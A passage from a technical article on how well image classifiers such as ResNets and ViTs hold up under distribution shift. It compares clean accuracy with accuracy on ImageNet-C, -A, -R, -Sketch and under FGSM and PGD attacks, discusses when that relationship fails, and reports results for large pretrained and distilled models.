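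Standard networks with nearly the same clean accuracy can differ by several points in average accuracy under corruption. In Taori and colleagues' results, VGG-19 with batch normalisation scores 74.2% on clean images and 37.9% under corruption, while DenseNet-121 scores 74.4% and 43.5%. Clean accuracy therefore helps predict corruption accuracy across a wide range of models, but it is a poor way to choose between two models with similar clean scores.

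Augmentation can move a model much further from the trend. The ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix has an effective robustness of 14.2 points on ImageNet-C. It leads the standard ResNet-50 by more, 16.7 points, because the standard model is itself about three points below the trend. Comparing other models with the standard ResNet-50 therefore slightly overstates their robustness relative to the trend.

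A ResNet-50 trained on four of the test's corruptions has about the same effective robustness, 13.3 points. A high value can therefore come from training on corruptions used in the test, so it is not enough to show a more general improvement.

#### ImageNet-A

Models with lower clean accuracy than ResNet-50 score barely above chance on ImageNet-A. Among more accurate models, each extra percentage point of clean accuracy on ImageNet-A's 200 classes goes with at least eight more percentage points on ImageNet-A.

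The bend comes mostly from the ImageNet-A filter, which lowers the accuracy of ResNet-50 and similar, weaker models to near zero. If the dataset's builders had filtered with a more accurate network, the bend would probably appear at a higher clean accuracy. Taori and colleagues therefore fit separate lines to the models below and above ResNet-50's clean accuracy.

Like ImageNet-A, the language test SWAG was filtered to remove examples that existing models got right. When SWAG came out, the best model scored 59% and a human expert scored 85%. Two months later a new model, BERT, scored 86%. For both tests, very low initial scores were a poor guide to how long the test would stay hard. Because ImageNet-A accuracy rises steeply with clean accuracy, a ResNet and a ViT with slightly different clean accuracy can also have very different ImageNet-A scores.

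#### ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch

ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch follow the general pattern. Standard models with higher clean accuracy tend to score higher on both tests, and some models trained on extra data score far above that trend. Even very weak models, such as one that gives each image the label of the most similar training image, fall near the lines fitted to neural networks on these two tests, but they fit the lines for ImageNet-A and ObjectNet poorly. The plots for ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch look alike, partly because ImageNet-R contains many of the ImageNet-Sketch drawings.

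On ImageNet-R, effective robustness reaches 29.1 points for models trained on more data, but several ResNets trained with extra images are on or below the line. Without extra data, a ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix reaches 10.2 points. The highest accuracy without extra data is 57.8%, from an EfficientNet trained with AdvProp, which has an effective robustness of 7.5 points. Part of its lead over ResNet-50 comes from its much higher clean accuracy.

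#### FGSM

Clean accuracy is a poor predictor of accuracy on FGSM inputs. In Mao and colleagues' comparison, DeepAugment more than doubled ResNet-50's accuracy under FGSM while its clean accuracy barely changed.

Taori and colleagues tested many more networks, but with PGD instead of FGSM. Their scores are averages over four attacks. Two of the attacks limit the change to each pixel, to 0.5/255 or 2/255, and the other two limit the overall size of the change.

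| Model | Clean accuracy (%) | Mean accuracy under PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.5 | 24.1 |
| SqueezeNet 1.1 | 58.2 | 16.1 |
| VGG-19 with batch normalisation | 74.2 | 16.5 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1 | 21.2 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 76.5 | 31.1 |
| ResNet-101 | 77.4 | 21.9 |
| ResNet-50 trained with Gaussian noise | 73.0 | 43.9 |

From AlexNet to ResNet-50, clean accuracy rises by almost 20 points, but accuracy under PGD falls by 3 points. Training ResNet-50 with Gaussian noise doubles its accuracy under PGD and lowers its clean accuracy by about 3 points. Miller and colleagues' formula predicts this exception, because the attack computes a separate change for each model from that model's own gradient.

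### Do ResNets and ViTs share a line?

We can't answer this question from either study's fits, because neither study's ImageNet models include a ViT trained on ImageNet alone. Comparing two models with equal clean accuracy gives a rough answer. The trend predicts the same shifted accuracy for both, so the difference in their shifted accuracy equals the difference in their effective robustness, regardless of where the trend line lies.

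Bhojanapalli and colleagues' ViT-B/16 and ResNet-101x1, both trained only on ImageNet-1K, score within 2 points of each other on ImageNet-C, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R, so a single line could well relate clean accuracy to accuracy on these tests for both models. Bai and colleagues' DeiT-S scores 9 to 10 points higher on ImageNet-C and ImageNet-A than a ResNet-50 with the same clean accuracy when each is trained with its own recipe. On ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, Mao and colleagues' better-trained ResNet-50 matches or slightly beats DeiT-S despite its lower clean accuracy.

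On ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, ResNets and ViTs seem to follow roughly the same relationship between clean accuracy and accuracy on the test. On ImageNet-C, DeiT is more accurate than most ResNets with similar clean accuracy, but better training recipes for ResNet-50 close much of the gap. ImageNet-A favors the ViT in any comparison because its images were selected for being misclassified by a ResNet-50. Clean accuracy hardly predicts accuracy under FGSM.

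### Why a smaller gap does not mean a better model

The simplest measure of robustness is the gap between accuracy on clean and shifted images, but it is easy to misread. Hendrycks and colleagues report error rates for models including a ResNet-50 adversarially trained with an epsilon of 4/255, both on ImageNet-R and on ordinary photographs of the same 200 classes.

| ResNet-50 version | Error on photographs (%) | Error on ImageNet-R (%) | Gap (points) |
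|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 7.9 | 63.9 | 56.0 |
| Adversarially trained | 25.1 | 68.6 | 43.5 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 8.0 | 53.2 | 45.2 |

Adversarial training narrows the gap between error on renditions and error on photographs by 12.5 points, because error on photographs rises by 17.2 points and error on renditions by only 4.7. DeepAugment with AugMix leaves a slightly wider gap than adversarial training, but its error on renditions is 15 points lower. A classifier that guessed at random would have no gap, and relative mCE favors weak classifiers in the same way.

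Effective robustness only partly corrects for this. It accounts for the lower shifted accuracy expected of a less accurate model, but a model can still score higher on it while losing accuracy on both sets, as method A does in the invented example. Reporting relative robustness, or the two accuracies side by side, reveals such cases.

Adversarial training doesn't always raise error on renditions. Taori and colleagues tested a network that combines it with layers designed to remove noise from the network's internal features. On ImageNet-R, the network had an effective robustness of 22.7 points and a relative robustness of +5.7.

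### Do gains on synthetic corruptions carry over to real images?

Taori and colleagues found little sign that methods that help on ImageNet-C also help on real photographs. Such transfer would be especially valuable because corruptions are easy to generate. Excluding standard models, they compared effective robustness under corruption with effective robustness on natural shifts (test sets of unmodified images). The correlation was 0.24 for ImageNetV2 and −0.01 for ObjectNet, but higher for single video frames, at 0.61 and 0.52. Effective robustness to PGD attacks had a correlation of −0.05 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2.

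Some individual corruptions had higher correlations. Robustness to brightness changes had a correlation of 0.56 with robustness on ImageNetV2, but models trained on brightness changes were not substantially more robust on ImageNetV2. A correlation isn't enough to show that training on a corruption will help with other changes. For example, a model trained on images with altered colour saturation lost only 1 point of accuracy when saturation changed, compared with 12 for an ordinary model, but it lost 18 points between neighbouring video frames, compared with 19 for the ordinary model.

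Hendrycks and colleagues dispute the general conclusion that robustness methods can't help with natural shifts. In their experiments, augmentation that helped on ImageNet-C also lowered error on ImageNet-R and on real blurry photographs, which they call clear evidence against that view. They also cite work that found statistical biases in how Recht and colleagues built ImageNetV2 and estimated that, after correcting for them, accuracy drops by only 3.6%. ImageNetV2 would then be a weak test of robustness, since there would be little lost accuracy to recover.

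However, their own results include natural shifts on which augmentation gave no useful improvement. They trained classifiers to recognise types of business from pictures of shop fronts in North America. A ResNet-50 had an error of 27.2% on new pictures from the same countries and 56.7% on pictures from France. AugMix reduced the error in France only to 55.4%, and DeepAugment raised it to 59.1%. Testing on pictures from an older camera or an earlier year changed the error very little. On photographs of clothing that differed in size, viewpoint or amount of obstruction, no method improved accuracy by more than its gain on ordinary test images would explain.

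The two groups disagree more in their conclusions than in their measurements. Taori and colleagues added ImageNet-R and the DeepAugment models to their own collection. The ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix had an effective robustness of 14.2 points on ImageNet-C, 10.2 on ImageNet-R and −0.1 on ImageNetV2, and DeepAugment gave no benefit on ObjectNet. So the same model can be robust to some natural shifts and not to others. Across all the non-standard models, the correlation between robustness to corruption and robustness on ImageNet-R was only 0.35, but it was 0.76 among models with robustness methods other than adversarial training.

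Gains seem to carry over from synthetic to natural shifts when both change the same things in the image. Augmentations that disturb texture and fine detail help with blur and paintings, which also change them, but add no information about what French shop fronts look like. Adversarial training, which makes predictions stable under tiny changes, fits the same pattern. Robustness to PGD had a correlation of 0.84 with robustness to the worst of several nearly identical video frames. The kind of change in the image is therefore a more useful way to classify shifts than whether they are natural or synthetic.

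### When the trend fails

#### Wrong labels and misleading features

Models with higher clean accuracy can even have lower accuracy on shifted data. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) produced this reversal by combining wrong training labels with spurious features, which predict the label in the training data but have no real connection to it.

In one experiment, researchers trained small networks to classify handwritten digits by whether they were below 5. Each digit's colour also helped predict the answer. The researchers changed some of the training labels at random and trained the networks until they fitted every label, including the wrong ones. They then tested the networks on digits whose colour predicted the answer less reliably. When few labels were wrong, networks with higher accuracy on the original distribution also did better on the shifted one,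 but when many were wrong, the networks with higher original accuracy did worse on the shifted distribution.

The other experiment used satellite images in which the region of the world was correlated with the type of building or land use. The researchers fine-tuned more than 400 ImageNet-pretrained convolutional networks, including ResNet-50s. When they corrupted labels with a probability of 0.5 and the networks memorised them, the two accuracies moved in opposite directions. With correct labels the accuracies rose together, so the spurious regional features alone were not enough to make them diverge. They also rose together, though less regularly, when the networks did not fully memorise the wrong labels.

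Memorisation matters because a wrong label contradicts the useful features. To reproduce it, the network has to rely on details that have nothing to do with the class, and a shift can change those details. Sanyal and colleagues prove a version of this for linear classifiers. Let $n$ be the number of irrelevant features the classifier uses, with weights between $m$ and $M$ in size. Let $\nu$ measure how strongly the average shift pushes against those weights, $s$ the random spread of the shift, and $C$ the classifier's largest score for any positive example. If $C$ is at most $m\nu n$, the shift turns a correct positive answer into a wrong one with a probability of at least

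$$1-e^{-\Gamma}, \qquad \Gamma = \frac{n\,(m\nu - C/n)^2}{2s^2M^2}.$$

This probability approaches 1 as $n$ grows and the other quantities stay fixed. A larger dataset with the same share of wrong labels contains more wrong labels, so in simulations, adding data raised accuracy on the original distribution and lowered it on the shifted one.

ImageNet has misleading features, such as the backgrounds that cause mistakes on ImageNet-A. But when its organisers checked the labels, they found very few errors, a far lower rate than in the satellite experiment. The reversal is therefore more a warning about noisy datasets than an explanation of how ResNet-50 and ViT behave on the five tests.

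#### Subgroups hidden by averages

Average accuracy can also rise while accuracy on part of the data falls. In an invented example, 90% of the test images are indoor photographs and 10% are outdoor ones. A new model raises accuracy from 82% to 87% on the indoor images but lowers it from 60% to 40% on the outdoor ones. Overall test accuracy rises from 79.8% to 82.3%. If half the images in use are outdoor ones, overall accuracy in use falls from 71% to 63.5%.

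Sanyal and colleagues cite work by Liang and colleagues, who found that accuracy before and after a shift follows a curve instead of a line when the mix of subgroups changes. But on satellite images, Miller and colleagues found a line with an $R^2$ of about 0.98, even when they scored each model by its worst region, usually Africa. Averaging over ImageNet-C's corruptions hides a similar conflict, since training with PGD makes models more robust to some corruptions but less robust to contrast changes.

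The relationship fails most clearly on the tumour slides in their study. Models with 95% accuracy on slides from the original hospitals ranged from 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on slides from a new hospital. Averaging each model's accuracy over ten training runs didn't help, so random variation between runs was not the main cause. Training with colour changes that imitate different staining methods raised the $R^2$ between the two accuracies from 0.40 to 0.77.

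Another likely cause is that the new hospital supplied only ten slides, each cut into thousands of similar patches. Miller and colleagues imitated this on CIFAR-10 by filling a test set with altered copies of a few images, and the trend became much weaker. The $R^2$ rose from 0.66 to 0.94 when they used more distinct images. ImageNet-Sketch also contains copies, but it has dozens of drawings for most classes, so this problem should be much milder there.

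### Models pretrained on web data

Pretraining on other images sometimes lifts a model above the trend. On ImageNetV2, Taori and colleagues measured an effective robustness of 2.1 points for a ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes, 1.5 for ResNeXts pretrained on a billion Instagram images, and −0.2 for a ResNet-101 pretrained on JFT-300M. Miller and colleagues found that two CLIP models, which had no ImageNet training and a clean accuracy of only about 60%, were above the trend on all seven natural shifts they tried. Concurrent work found that fine-tuning such models raises their accuracy but lowers their effective robustness.

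Renditions in web data are one reason for the gains on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, but the final model need not be trained on them itself. *Accessing Vision Foundation Models via ImageNet-1K* (2024) introduced Proteus, which trains a ViT on ImageNet-1K to imitate DINOv2, a model pretrained without labels on 142 million images. The table compares Proteus with DINOv2 models of the same size.

| Model | Training images | Clean (%) | ImageNet-Sketch (%) | ImageNet-A (%) | ImageNet-R (%) | ImageNet-C error (lower is better) |
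|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 ViT-S/14 | 142 million | 81.2 | 40.2 | 34.1 | 53.4 | 54.3 |
| Proteus ViT-S/14 | 1.2 million | 81.8 | 39.8 | 31.1 | 51.0 | 50.5 |
| DINOv2 ViT-B/14 | 142 million | 83.4 | 50.5 | 55.5 | 63.9 | 42.8 |
| Proteus ViT-B/14 | 1.2 million | 84.9 | 51.0 | 52.4 | 63.4 | 38.6 |

Proteus, which is distilled from DINOv2, nearly matches it on ImageNet-R and beats it on ImageNet-C, although Proteus's own training images are ordinary ImageNet photographs. DeiT-B, trained on the same photographs without a teacher like DINOv2, scores 44.9% on ImageNet-R in Mao and colleagues' tests, against 63.4% for Proteus ViT-B. Distillation evidently transfers much of what DINOv2 learned from its larger dataset. "Trained on ImageNet-1K" therefore doesn't fully describe a distilled model, and grouping Proteus with the standard models would distort the trend.

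The best models now score far above the range in which researchers first fitted these lines. *DINOv3* (2025) compares large ViTs by freezing each network and training only a linear classifier on top with ImageNet-1K. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images alone, and PE-Core, SigLIP 2, AIMv2 and EVA-CLIP also learned from text. These are the results from August 2025:

| Model | Clean (%) | ImageNet-R (%) | ImageNet-Sketch (%) | ImageNet-A (%) | ImageNet-C error (lower is better) |
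|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PE-Core G/14 | 89.3 | 92.2 | 71.9 | 89.0 | 22.7 |
| SigLIP 2 g/16 | 89.1 | 92.2 | 71.8 | 84.6 | 30.0 |
| DINOv3 7B/16 | 88.4 | 91.1 | 71.3 | 86.9 | 19.6 |
| AIMv2 3B/14 | 87.9 | 82.3 | 67.1 | 74.5 | 29.5 |
| EVA-CLIP 18B/14 | 87.9 | 85.2 | 64.0 | 81.6 | 33.0 |
| DINOv2 g/14 | 87.3 | 81.1 | 65.4 | 81.7 | 24.1 |

The standard ResNet-50, by comparison, correctly classifies about a third of ImageNet-R images and a quarter of ImageNet-Sketch images. DINOv3's score of 19.6 on ImageNet-C is also much better than ResNet-50's, whether it is an mCE or a plain mean error. The models differ too much in size, resolution and data for the improvement to be credited to the ViT architecture. DINOv3 has about 7 billion parameters, more than 250 times as many as ResNet-50, and it classified 512-pixel images.

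Clean accuracy still predicts some of these scores better than others. Across the nine models that *DINOv3* tested in this way, including three not listed here, the correlation with clean accuracy is 0.98 for ImageNet-R but only 0.69 for robustness to corruption. Without Franca, the weakest of the nine, these correlations fall to 0.95 and 0.37. AIMv2 and EVA-CLIP have the same clean accuracy, but EVA-CLIP scores 7.1 points higher on ImageNet-A and 3.1 points lower on ImageNet-Sketch. SigLIP 2 is more accurate than DINOv3 on clean images, but its error on corrupted images is about 50% higher.

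ImageNet-Sketch now leaves the most room for improvement among the three tests scored by accuracy. It covers all 1,000 classes, and even PE-Core scores 17 points lower on it than on clean images, though mislabelled drawings account for a small part of that gap. ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A have only 200 classes each, which makes scores near 90% easier to reach. The comparison includes no adversarial test, and because clean accuracy predicts little about accuracy under attack, these scores don't give a good estimate of how the same models would do on FGSM inputs.
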